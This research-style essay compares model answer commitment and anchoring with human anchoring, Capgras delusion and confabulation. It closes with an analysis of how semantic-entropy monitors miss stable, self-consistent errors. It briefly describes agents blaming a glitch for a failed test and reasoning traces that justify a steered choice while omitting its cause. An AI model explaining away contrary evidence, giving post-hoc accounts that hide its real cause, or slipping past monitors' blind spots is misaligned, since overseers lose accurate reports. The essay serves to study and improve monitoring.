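How soon a model settles on an answer depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its trace. The first used a probe to read the model's internal activity. The second, forced answering, cut the trace short and made the model answer immediately. The third used another language model to judge whether the text so far pointed to an answer. They tested all three methods on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, with multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science.

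On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 traces by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in one answer was at least 90% throughout. In one of these traces, on the meaning of "New World Order", the model went through all four options three times while the probe's reading stayed the same. On GPQA-Diamond, the predictions were much less accurate at first and improved as the text progressed, most clearly for DeepSeek-R1.

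The probe predicts the model's answer whether or not that answer is right, so an early prediction isn't a sign of error. On a recall question, the model may simply have retrieved the right answer immediately. But if its initial answer is wrong, the reasoning that follows may do little to test it.

Probes of this kind can also mislead. Just before a model writes a candidate's name, its internal activity must contain the information needed to write it, and a probe could pick this up instead of a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separated the two by training probes at points just before a model named a wrong candidate. On a synthetic puzzle, a probe for the next name was right 97% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions, however,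 the final answer was easier to read than the next name, which fits Boppana and colleagues' result. The model, task and type of probe all changed between these tests, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

A model may still change an answer that a probe can already read. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed only when the answer it would give at that point is right and stays right at every later checkpoint. On step-by-step algorithms, models usually committed near the end of the trace. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped small Qwen 2.5 models after their first step on school mathematics problems. The models already had the answer in fewer than 5% of the problems they would go on to get right.

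Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, investigated how late in a trace a change still matters. They altered one step of a correct solution, for example by writing 15 × 2 = 32, and removed everything after it. They then measured how much the model's preference for the right answer fell:

Loss = (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin| × 100

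The margin is the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the best wrong one. If it drops from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. A negative loss means the damage widened the margin. Gemma 2 9B had a loss of −52.5% on logic puzzles, where it was 99% accurate, so it can't have been relying on the written steps.

Ye and colleagues report that the loss peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a solution and that later steps contribute little, but in their own results the peak ranges from step 5 of 8 in school mathematics to step 16 of 16 in the logic puzzles. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 problems per task. Because they cut the text at the altered step, a small loss can mean either that the step was unimportant or that the steps before it were already enough. *The Last Word Often Wins* reports that models reading a finished solution tend to take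 the answer written in it instead of retracing the steps, so changes near the end may matter because the answer is there. Ye and colleagues' results fit the view that answers to multi-step problems form late, but they don't establish a general cut-off.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point in each reasoning trace where the answer becomes fixed. When the researchers changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems, changes before that point did the most damage. Steps after it had little or no effect, even when they appeared to recheck the answer.

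A model can choose an action before it writes any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple probe to predict whether a model would call a tool. In some cases, the probe succeeded before the model had written a single token of reasoning. When they steered the model's internal activity along the direction the probe had found, the choice reversed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The trace then often contained a justification for the new choice.

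The written reasoning still influences a model's answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), three models almost always included an expected element in their answers. Adding a hint against it to the reasoning trace lowered that rate by 73 to 92 percentage points.

### Anchoring in people

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In front of participants, they spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

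Psychologists often express the size of the effect as an anchoring index:

Index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, this is 20 / 55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman used the index in a 1995 study of 156 students, described in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026). Fifty-three of the students estimated 15 quantities without an anchor, and the 15th and 85th percentiles of their answers became the low and high anchors for the other 103. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6.

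A person's own unfinished work can also be an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product whose correct value is 40,320. Some saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and others saw the same numbers in ascending order. The first few multiplications give a larger result in the descending version, and the median estimate was also larger, at 2,250 compared with 512 for the ascending version.

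One explanation for anchoring is insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move away from it, and stop as soon as they reach a value that seems plausible. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich studied this with questions such as when George Washington became president. Many Americans start from 1776, which they know is too early, and work forwards. The theory predicts that estimates will stay too close to the anchor, and that rewards or warnings will reduce the error by making people adjust further. Epley and Gilovich found that rewards and warnings helped when people came up with the anchor themselves, but not when an experimenter supplied it.

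Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed that anchoring works through selective accessibility. To decide whether a quantity is above or below the anchor, people first consider whether it might equal the anchor. This brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, which are then the easiest to recall when people make their own estimate. On this account, a general warning or more thought should help little, because the extra thought draws on the same one-sided facts. Looking for reasons why the anchor is wrong should help more. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Timothy Pfeiffer found that this helped car experts who were asked to value a used car.

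The two explanations may apply to different kinds of anchor. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) reports that researchers now think insufficient adjustment does not explain every case of anchoring.

In everyday work, the anchor is often a label. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Dan Ly, Paul Shekelle and Zirui Song (2023) studied 108,019 patients with heart failure who came to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments with shortness of breath. Heart failure can cause this symptom, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lungs. For 4.1% of the patients, staff mentioned heart failure when they recorded the reason for the visit, before the physician arrived.

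When the note mentioned it, physicians were 4.6 percentage points less likely to test for an embolism, compared with an overall testing rate of 13.2%. The tests they did order came 15.5 minutes later on average. They were also 0.15 percentage points less likely to diagnose an embolism in the emergency department, where the overall rate was 0.23%. But the share of patients who eventually received the diagnosis, about 1.1% overall, did not differ significantly between the groups.

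The similar eventual rates are evidence against the possibility that staff wrote "heart failure" for patients who were less likely to have a clot. But an observational study can't exclude every other difference between the groups. If the label was the cause, it led staff to look less for contrary evidence. The resulting medical record can be coherent because it lacks the test results that might have contradicted the diagnosis.

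### Anchoring in language models

Huang and colleagues gave eleven models a version of the human experiment. They asked, for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. For each of 60 such questions, they generally collected 100 answers after a high anchor and 100 after a low one. Another 40 questions followed an irrelevant number, such as 114 on a slot machine before a question about the weight of a pelican. They counted a question as anchored if the shift in answers was both statistically significant and large, meaning an index above 0.4 or, for the irrelevant numbers, an average change of more than 20%.

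By this standard, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22% to 61% across models. The average index ran from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama 3.2 1B, a span that extends below and above the human range. The two reasoning models had the lowest shares, but they were also far larger than most of the others, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of size.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts from the same four families, and varied how long the models could think. The seven models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered on a 7-point or 11-point scale. Answers shifted towards the anchor in all seven, by 16% of the scale on average, or about 1.6 steps on the longer scale. Longer thinking did not reliably reduce the shift.

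That result comes from five anchoring questions and fairly short reasoning. GPT-5.1 used about 118 thinking tokens at every setting above zero, Claude averaged at most 620, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 1,600. Much longer reasoning might still help. Earlier findings also conflict, according to the review in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026). Takenami and colleagues found less anchoring in reasoning models during price negotiations, whereas Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models despite step-by-step reasoning.

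General warnings have done little to reduce anchoring. When Huang and colleagues told two small models to think carefully, the share of questions with anchored answers rose slightly, from 35% to 37% for one and from 40% to 43% for the other. Lou and Sun's models remained anchored even when told to ignore the anchor. More specific prompts did a little better. Having the model first set out a standard for judging its answer cut the share from 35% to 25% in Llama 3.1 8B but made no real difference in Qwen2.5 7B. When Kraishan had models restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell on all five questions, but the average reduction was only 1.5% of the scale and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

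Knowledge makes a much larger difference. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested GPT-OSS 120B on general-knowledge questions and on questions about invented quantities. The median anchoring index was 0 for the general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented quantities. Naming the anchoring experiment in the prompt did not reduce the index. However, the anchor was the only information the model had about an invented quantity, so relying on it may have been sensible.

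The same doubt applies, less strongly, to any question where the anchor could look like a hint. Jhang's design addresses this by presenting the same numbers either as the output of a random generator or as figures from a reliable source. A model that weighs evidence well may move towards figures from a reliable source, so only movement towards the random numbers is clearly a bias.

### Which parts of the comparison researchers have tested

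| Part of the human account | Evidence from models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary number shifts estimates | Huang and colleagues; Kraishan | Tested and found |
| General warnings do little against a supplied anchor | Huang and colleagues | Tested and found, mainly in small models |
| More thought does little against a supplied anchor | Kraishan, with conflicting earlier results | Tested, unsettled |
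| One's own unfinished work shapes the result | *Well Begun, Half Done* | Tested and found, on different tasks |
| People start at the anchor and adjust too little | None in these experiments | Likeness only |
| The anchor brings matching facts to mind | Indirect | Mostly likeness |
| An early label reduces the search for contrary evidence | None in these experiments | Likeness only |

A trace may look like adjustment, for example if it starts with 2,500 fjords, describes that as too high and ends with 2,000. The work on early answers shows that such text need not reflect how the model reached its estimate. A proper test would force an answer at several points in the trace and check whether the estimates start at the anchor and move away in steps.

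Mussweiler and Strack used reaction times as evidence for selective accessibility. People who had compared the average price of a German car with a high figure were quicker to recognise words linked to expensive cars. Research on models has so far located where the anchor has its influence, but has not shown which information it makes more accessible. Huang and colleagues found that the anchor words mattered mainly in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) found that high and low anchors act through largely shared pathways in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A closer counterpart to the human experiment would test whether a high anchor makes the model more likely to produce facts that fit a high answer.

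The emergency-department finding would matter most for agents, which choose what evidence to gather. The anchoring experiments above recorded models' answers to questions, so they can't show whether an early label makes an agent run fewer checks. An experiment could vary the label in an agent's instructions and count the checks the agent runs.

People and models also differ in ways that affect the remedy. Sinha and colleagues point out that people usually get better at a repetitive task with practice, whereas the models they tested got worse as their own errors built up. However, an operator can delete a false line from a model's input and run the model again, which helped in their experiments, while a physician who has read the triage note can't erase it from memory.

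## Delusions in people and how far the comparison holds

An anchor shifts people's estimates, but most people will drop an estimate when shown the right figure. A person with a delusion keeps the belief and often reinterprets contrary evidence to fit it. An agent that finds a failed test in its log and blames a glitch does something similar, so coherent errors can look like delusions.

The nearest clinical term to "coherent delusion", which is not a psychiatric diagnosis, is "systematised delusion". Quebec's French-language office (OQLF) defines this in *délire systématisé* as a delusion that gradually forms around a single or dominant idea in an apparently logical and coherent way.

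### What counts as a delusion

DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Its glossary adds that the belief is false, rests on incorrect inference about external reality, and is not ordinarily accepted in the person's culture.

*Delusion* (Sullivan-Bissett, 2024) reviews the objections to this definition. Someone could form and defend a belief exactly as a deluded person does and happen to be right. Some delusions are impossible to refute in practice, so it is unclear what would count as proof against them. The exemption for shared beliefs rules out group delusions without justification. Philosophers also disagree about whether delusions are beliefs, partly because people don't always act on them.

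Neither wording mentions muddled thinking. Whether a belief is a delusion depends mainly on how the person holding it responds to evidence, so it can be a delusion even if they give an orderly argument for it.

Systematised delusions are typical of delusional disorder, an illness in which delusions are the main symptom. Rossi Grauenfels, Henriksen and Nordgaard (2026), in *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia*, reread the case descriptions of the psychiatrists who first defined it. These patients try to make their delusional ideas agree with one another and with their beliefs about the shared social world. Emil Kraepelin, who separated the illness from schizophrenia in 1899, observed that they remove contradictions and unclear facts as far as possible. One of Karl Jaspers's patients, who had a delusion of jealousy, remembered hearing his wife described as a "floral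 arrangement" (*Blumenarrangement*) and now "knew" that the words referred to her affair with a Mr Blum.

Rossi Monti, another psychiatric author the review discusses, compared a delusional system to a scientific theory with a fixed core and a protective belt. The patient may protect the core by revising beliefs in the belt to meet an objection. A clinician can therefore win an argument about a detail without weakening the delusion.

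### Disorder and delusion vary separately

*What is schizophrenia* distinguishes disorders in the form of thought, which show in speech that slips off track or loses its connections, from disorders in its content, which include delusions.

Studies using factor analysis, which groups symptoms that tend to rise and fall together across patients, support the distinction. In 1987 Peter Liddle found three groups of symptoms in schizophrenia. One was reduced speech, feeling and movement, another was disorganisation, and the third contained delusions and hallucinations. *syndromes of schizophrenia* explains that Liddle analysed individual symptoms instead of a standard rating scale's subscales, which had mixed disorganisation with the first group.

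Later studies mostly agree. Dazzi (2024) combined published factor analyses of two standard rating scales. The largest meta-analysis, which covered 34 analyses and 5,219 people, again put delusions and hallucinations in one group and disorganisation in another. *Fronto-temporal dysfunction in schizophrenia* reports the same split in 43 patients who had never taken antipsychotic drugs, so medication is unlikely to explain it. The exact grouping varies. In *Relationship between polygenic risk scores and symptom dimensions of schizophrenia and schizotypy*, disorganisation joined the first of Liddle's groups and delusions separated from hallucinations, but delusions and disorganisation were still in different groups.

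Symptoms from separate groups can still occur in the same person, and disorganisation affects about half of people with schizophrenia. An examiner who listened only for derailed speech would therefore notice some deluded patients, but would miss those whose delusions were orderly. Such patients are common in delusional disorder, where earlier studies found stronger conviction and less disorganisation than in schizophrenia. A coherence check likewise misses mistaken reasoning that is orderly, because it also examines form.

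### Two factors in Capgras delusion

A person with Capgras delusion believes that an identical-looking stranger has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse. To explain single-theme delusions like this one, Coltheart, Langdon and McKay (2011) ask in *Delusional belief* what brought the idea to mind and why the person accepted it despite so much evidence against it. The two-factor theory attributes the two to separate impairments.

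The first factor in Capgras delusion is a missing bodily response to familiar faces, which normally change the skin's electrical conductance more than unfamiliar faces do. *Abductive inference and delusional belief* (Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton, 2010) cites four studies that found no such difference in Capgras patients. The patient's face recognition works, but it is disconnected from the autonomic nervous system, which controls involuntary responses such as sweating. His body therefore reacts to his wife's face as it would to a stranger's.

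This can't be the whole explanation. People with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobes, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, also lack the response but still recognise their families. Coltheart and colleagues list seven delusions with the same pattern. For example, patients with pure autonomic failure have no such responses to anything, but they don't conclude that they are dead, as people with Cotard delusion do. *Can delusions be understood linguistically?* makes a similar point about people with phantom limbs or tinnitus, who have compelling abnormal experiences but easily reject strange explanations for them.

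The theory therefore adds a second factor, a fault in evaluating beliefs. Coltheart and colleagues suggest that it results from damage to the right frontal lobe, which is common in deluded patients. They cite the case of AR, a woman whose left arm was paralysed after a stroke and who believed that the arm was her mother's. When clinicians ran ice water into her left ear, which stimulates the right side of the brain, she acknowledged the arm as her own, but the delusion was back two hours later. This suggests that her ability to revise beliefs was weak but present.

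Not everyone accepts that a second factor is necessary. Brendan Maher argued that delusions are normal reasoning applied to abnormal experiences. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* describes the two-factor account as probably the current orthodoxy but argues that the second factors proposed so far don't establish that anything is wrong with how the patient forms or maintains beliefs.

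### The Bayesian version

Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton express the theory with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities when evidence arrives. Let O be the missing response. For the two hypotheses, that the woman is a stranger and that she is the man's wife, the rule is:

P(stranger | O) / P(wife | O) = [P(stranger) / P(wife)] × [P(O | stranger) / P(O | wife)]

The first ratio on the right compares how probable each hypothesis was before the evidence (the priors). The second compares how strongly each hypothesis predicts the evidence (the likelihoods). The paper illustrates the rule with invented numbers.

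1. The priors are 0.01 for a stranger and 0.99 for the wife, a ratio of 1/99.
2. The missing response has a probability of 0.999 if she is a stranger and 0.001 if she is his wife, a ratio of 999.
3. The product is 999/99, so the odds are about 10 to 1 that she is a stranger.
4. This is a probability of 0.91.

On these numbers, a man who reasoned perfectly would conclude that the woman was a stranger. Coltheart and colleagues place the fault at the next stage, when friends recognise her, her ring has his wife's initials in it and she knows things only his wife could know. Elsewhere they give such evidence a probability of 0.90 if she is his wife and 0.01 if she is a stranger. Multiplying the odds that she is a stranger, 10.1, by 0.01/0.90 gives 0.11, which is a probability of 0.10. They propose that patients with ventromedial damage make this revision, while Capgras patients never take in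 the new evidence.

McKay objects in *Delusional Inference* that the prior is far too high. A man who sees his wife once a day and sets the prior that she is a stranger at 0.01 would expect an impostor more than three times a year. McKay tries 0.00027, or about one impostor every ten years, which is still generous. The odds that she is a stranger then fall to 0.27, so the man should conclude that she is his wife.

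With likelihoods of 0.999 and 0.001, the stranger hypothesis is the more probable one only if its prior is above 0.001. Coltheart and colleagues could reply that the missing response is stronger evidence than they assumed. At McKay's prior, however, the response would have to be about 3,700 times as likely to be missing with a stranger as with the wife. None of these numbers comes from measurements of patients, so the example shows that someone could reach the delusion rationally, but it can't show that patients do.

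McKay suggests instead that the second factor is a bias towards whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence, with too little regard for how probable it was beforehand. In McKay's model, a number x pulls every prior towards an equal share:

Adjusted prior = prior − x × (prior − 1/n)

Here n is the number of hypotheses. With n = 2 and x = 0.02, this small pull raises the stranger's prior 38-fold, from 0.00027 to 0.0103, and brings back the delusion.

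| | Original example | Lower prior | Lower prior with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior for a stranger | 0.01 | 0.00027 | 0.00027, adjusted to 0.0103 |
| Likelihood ratio | 999 | 999 | 999 |
| Odds for a stranger | 10.1 | 0.27 | 10.4 |
| Probability of a stranger | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.91 |

McKay also objects to the timing this account requires. If the second factor stops a patient from taking in new evidence, it must begin after the missing response has produced the belief but before anyone argues against it. If it had begun earlier, the patient could not have registered that the response was missing. Such a patient should also be unable to learn about a change of government or of the weather, and McKay knows of no evidence for such a general inability to learn. Coltheart and colleagues partly anticipate this point by arguing that a weakened system can handle passing evidence but not a missing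 response that recurs every time the man sees his wife.

McKay's account explains the start of the belief better than its persistence. Friends' testimony is also evidence, and the hypothesis that the woman is the man's wife explains it better. If the testimony is as strong as assumed above, McKay's formula with the same bias lowers the probability that she is a stranger from 0.91 to about 0.09. The delusion persists only if the testimony is weaker, or if the man counts the missing response as new evidence each time he meets her.

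In *Bayesian Models, Delusional Beliefs, and Epistemic Possibilities*, Parrott proposes a different fault. People with Capgras delusion may consider more things possible, given what they know, than other people do. Someone who takes the possibility of an impostor seriously might give it a higher prior than McKay allows.

### Experiments on gathering and using evidence

Psychologists have looked for the second factor in tasks unrelated to a patient's delusion. The best known is the beads task. In the version that Huq, Garety and Hemsley published in 1988, one hidden jar held 85 red beads and 15 yellow ones, and another held the reverse. The experimenter drew up to 20 beads from one jar, and participants said when they had decided which jar it was. *A Proposed Probabilistic Method for Distinguishing Between Delusions and Other Environmental Judgements* reports that the study included 15 patients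 with active delusions, 15 with other disorders and 15 controls. Nearly half of the deluded participants decided after one bead, which researchers call jumping to conclusions.

Deciding after one or two beads is not obviously a mistake. If the jars are equally probable at the start, one red bead makes the mostly red jar 85% probable, and a second raises this to 97%. McKay points out that participants usually earn nothing for waiting, and that when the priors are equal, the first draw can't distinguish a bias towards explanation from correct Bayesian reasoning.

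The evidence that deluded people decide sooner is mixed. *Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents* cites a meta-analysis in which people with psychosis asked for fewer beads before deciding than healthy people did, and those with delusions asked for fewer than those without. *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions* (So and Kwok, 2015) also found that 28 patients with delusions decided sooner than people without a diagnosis. But among those without a diagnosis, people prone to delusion-like ideas decided no sooner than others, and they decided later on the easier version of the task.

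A larger study, *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders*, used a variant with fish. In it, 53% of 300 patients jumped to conclusions, compared with 41% of 51 controls. The difference was not statistically significant, although with so few controls the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size. Jumping to conclusions also had no significant link with how firmly patients held their delusions, which is harder to reconcile with the theory.

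Some of the effect may come from how researchers run the task. *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making* reports that only three of 35 studies in a meta-analysis clearly described the test conditions, which may have differed between patients and controls. Sullivan-Bissett cites work by Sulik and colleagues in which the link between jumping to conclusions and delusion-like beliefs shrank greatly or disappeared once they excluded careless participants.

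A second task tests how people respond to evidence that contradicts their first idea. In the example from *The hyper-systemizing hypothesis*, participants read that Jenny can't fall asleep and rate several explanations, such as worry about an exam or excitement about Christmas morning. They then learn that she can't wait for morning to come. Worry about the exam is a "lure", an explanation that seems plausible at first but becomes less so with more evidence. The version in *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* has six scenarios, each with three facts and four explanations: one true, two lures and one absurd. People score badly at using evidence if they still rate the lures highly at the end or rate the absurd explanation highly at any point.

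The task's usual name, the bias against disconfirmatory evidence, may be too narrow. *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* describes a study that included 43 patients with delusions. The severely deluded patients gave higher ratings to explanations that the facts had undermined and lower ratings to those that the facts had confirmed. They seem to have used both kinds of new evidence less well, not just evidence that contradicted an explanation. People with autism also tend to rate undermined explanations too highly, so the pattern isn't specific to delusions.

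Interviews about the delusion itself give clearer results. *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, a review of meta-analyses, reports a medium association between inflexible belief and the overall severity of delusions in people with psychotic disorders. The association was medium to large for conviction and small for preoccupation and distress. These figures are partly circular, because psychiatrists define delusions as beliefs that resist change.

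Researchers also disagree about how much of the difference on the beads and Jenny tasks reflects general cognitive ability. Both tasks require people to remember and combine information, so a group with weaker memory could do worse for reasons unrelated to delusions. Comparing deluded and non-deluded patients of equal ability would help, but it might also hide a real cause of delusions. Aimola Davies and Davies have proposed that the second factor is itself an impairment of working memory or of executive function (the control of attention and planning).

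### Confabulation

Confabulation, which clinicians sometimes call "honest lying", is giving a false account without intending to deceive. Coltheart and colleagues describe it in patients with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. When asked how he knows, a man who believes this about his wife often mentions differences in her looks or behaviour that don't exist.

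On their account, he can't give the real reason because people are not conscious of their autonomic responses. The first thing he is aware of is the thought that this isn't his wife. He comes up with reasons afterwards to support that belief, so they fit it. An interviewer who checked only whether his reasons matched his conclusion would find nothing wrong.

Language models also produce reasons after the fact. When Esakkiraja and colleagues changed a model's choice by altering its internal activity, the reasoning trace often justified the new choice. The researchers knew that the justification left out the cause because they had introduced it themselves. This resembles confabulation, in which people give reasons that omit the real cause. But people who confabulate believe what they say, and finding out whether a model's account is honest in this sense requires separate tests, just as detecting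 feigned symptoms does in the clinic.

### Where the comparison with models holds

The comparison is closest in how a belief absorbs contrary evidence. Suppose the man with Capgras delusion decides that the stranger has studied his wife's life. A well-prepared impostor would know the couple's secrets, so the woman's knowledge of them now has a probability of 0.90 whether she is his wife or an impostor. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 10 to 1. The man should also lower his prior, because well-prepared impostors are rarer than impostors in general. If he assumes the preparation without lowering the prior, each step of his argument looks reasonable and no evidence of this kind can change his mind.

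An agent can explain away contrary evidence in the same way when it blames a glitch for a failed test, since a glitch predicts the failure as well as a real fault does. It can also do this when it believes that a computer network is a realistic simulation, because a good simulation would show almost everything that a real network shows. In both examples, the agent would pass a check on whether it mentioned the contrary evidence. It would be more useful to ask what the agent would have expected to see if its belief were false.

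But this likeness is not specific to delusions. Coltheart and colleagues compare their patients with scientists who reject results that their theory can't explain, and see the delusion as a highly exaggerated form of the same tendency. So a model that explains away a test result might be more like an ordinary person defending a theory than like a patient.

Nothing in a model corresponds to the first factor, the failed skin response, which is a measurable and lasting fault in what reaches the patient. A false line in the prompt or trace resembles it in that the line is present at every step until someone removes it. But the patient's abnormal signal is private, whereas an operator can read everything in the model's input and give the same text to a person or another model. If that person or model reaches a different conclusion, the input alone didn't force the error.

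Delusions are also more persistent than many model errors. A man with Capgras delusion still has it when he goes from home to the clinic. A model's mistake may disappear with a different prompt, as the Arctic fox answer did, and in the 2026 case fresh instances judged the same evidence differently. However, Capgras delusion can wax and wane, and AR's delusion vanished for two hours. Some model errors also persist, because errors learned in training can return in every new conversation. But repetition alone doesn't show that a model resists evidence, since it may correct itself as soon as someone supplies the right answer.

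### What would show a shared mechanism

Similar behaviour can have different causes, and the patient studies above did not test language models. The two-factor theory does suggest experiments that could distinguish between those causes.

To test whether a general fault in evaluating beliefs makes models hold on to a false premise, researchers could give many models the same false premise followed by the same contrary evidence, then test each model on neutral stories like Jenny's. If there is such a fault, the models that hold on to the premise should also be worse at using evidence in the stories, even among models of equal general ability. If they do as well as the others, the fault is probably specific to that premise or context.

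In another test, researchers could present the contrary evidence before the false premise in half the runs, keeping the total information the same. A reasoner who followed Bayes' theorem would reach the same probability in either order. A large difference would suggest early commitment, which the previous section traced to the way models continue their own text. It would not by itself distinguish models from patients, because on Coltheart and colleagues' account the order matters for patients too. Researchers could test McKay's account by varying how improbable the false premise is. A model with the bias McKay describes would accept very improbable premises almost as readily as mildly improbable ones, as long as they explained the evidence.

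Another useful test is to delete the false premise. If the belief disappears and the model then handles other odd premises well, the error depended on that one premise. A delusion-like fault in evaluation should remain after the deletion and cause another error when the model is given a new odd premise.

The strongest evidence for a shared mechanism would be activity inside the model that controls how much contrary evidence changes its conclusions on unrelated topics. Strengthening that activity should weaken a false belief without supplying new facts, as the ice water seems to have done for AR. Even this would show only that the two systems fail in functionally similar ways, since a model has no frontal lobe to damage.

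## Monitors that compare repeated answers

Many monitors for language models run one question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of error. This requires only the model's outputs, so an operator can do it even when the developer keeps the reasoning trace and internal activity private. But repetition does not expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Similarly, a man with Capgras delusion will usually give the same mistaken answer however often a clinician asks whether the woman beside him is his wife.

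### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, whatever their wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes how to compute it in three steps.

1. Run the question ten times at temperature 1.
2. Sort the answers into groups that share a meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. A second language model judges this.
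3. Compute the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c, calculated from the token probabilities of its answers. If the operator can't see those probabilities, they can use the group's share of the ten answers instead, which works about as well. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural.

If all ten answers fall into one group, p is 1 and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. If they split into groups of 5, 3 and 2, it is

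−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats.

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum score, ln 10, or about 2.30. The formula uses only the group sizes, so a split of 5, 3 and 2 scores 1.03 whether the right answer is in the largest group, the smallest or none of them.

The grouping step can go wrong. When Farquhar's team asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the question.

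Across six open models and five sets of questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for both entropy computed on the exact wording and a classifier trained on the models' internal activity. For longer texts, the researchers broke biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and compared new answers to those questions with the original claim.

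Farquhar and colleagues try to detect only confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. (The clinical term in the previous section is broader, since a patient may confabulate the same story every time.) They exclude errors learned from false training data, lies told for a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They write that their method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad".

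They took the method's success as a sign that arbitrary errors were a main type of mistake in the models they tested, which included Llama 2 and GPT-4. That may be less true of later models. On short factual questions, arbitrary errors are the kind that becomes rarer as models grow, so results from 2024 may overstate how much the method catches now.

### The recall ceiling

Call a self-consistent error stable for short. The limit on any monitor that scores only disagreement follows in three steps.

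1. A stable error produces one group, so its entropy is 0.
2. No answer can score lower than 0. A rule that flags this error must therefore flag every other unanimous answer too, including the right ones, which are usually most of the model's output.
3. A usable rule passes all unanimous answers. If a share s of the errors is stable, recall can be at most 1 − s.

More samples don't raise this ceiling. If the model gives the same answer with probability 1, its samples will all agree, whether there are ten or ten thousand. Extra samples do expose some errors that the model makes almost every time. If it gives a wrong answer 98% of the time, ten samples all agree in 82% of tests, but a hundred samples all agree in only 13%. However, a right answer given 98% of the time produces disagreement just as often, so a larger sample measures the rate of disagreement more precisely without showing whether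 the usual answer is right.

The ceiling can fall while a model improves. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong and u the share of right answers that are unanimous. Then

P(wrong | unanimous) = e × s / (e × s + (1 − e) × u)

The table applies this to two invented models with u = 0.9. The first is wrong 20% of the time, and 30% of its errors are stable. The second is wrong 10% of the time, and 60% of its errors are stable.

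| Per 1,000 answers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 200 | 100 |
| Stable errors | 60 | 60 |
| Unanimous right answers | 720 | 810 |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 60 / 780 = 7.7% | 60 / 870 = 6.9% |
| Highest possible recall | 70% | 40% |
| Share of alarms that are real errors | 140 / 220 = 64% | 40 / 130 = 31% |

The last row assumes that the monitor flags any disagreement. The second model makes half as many errors as the first, but the monitor passes 60 errors from each. An operator who checks only the accuracy of the passed answers would see the error rate fall slightly, from 7.7% to 6.9%, and might not notice that the monitor misses most of the second model's errors.

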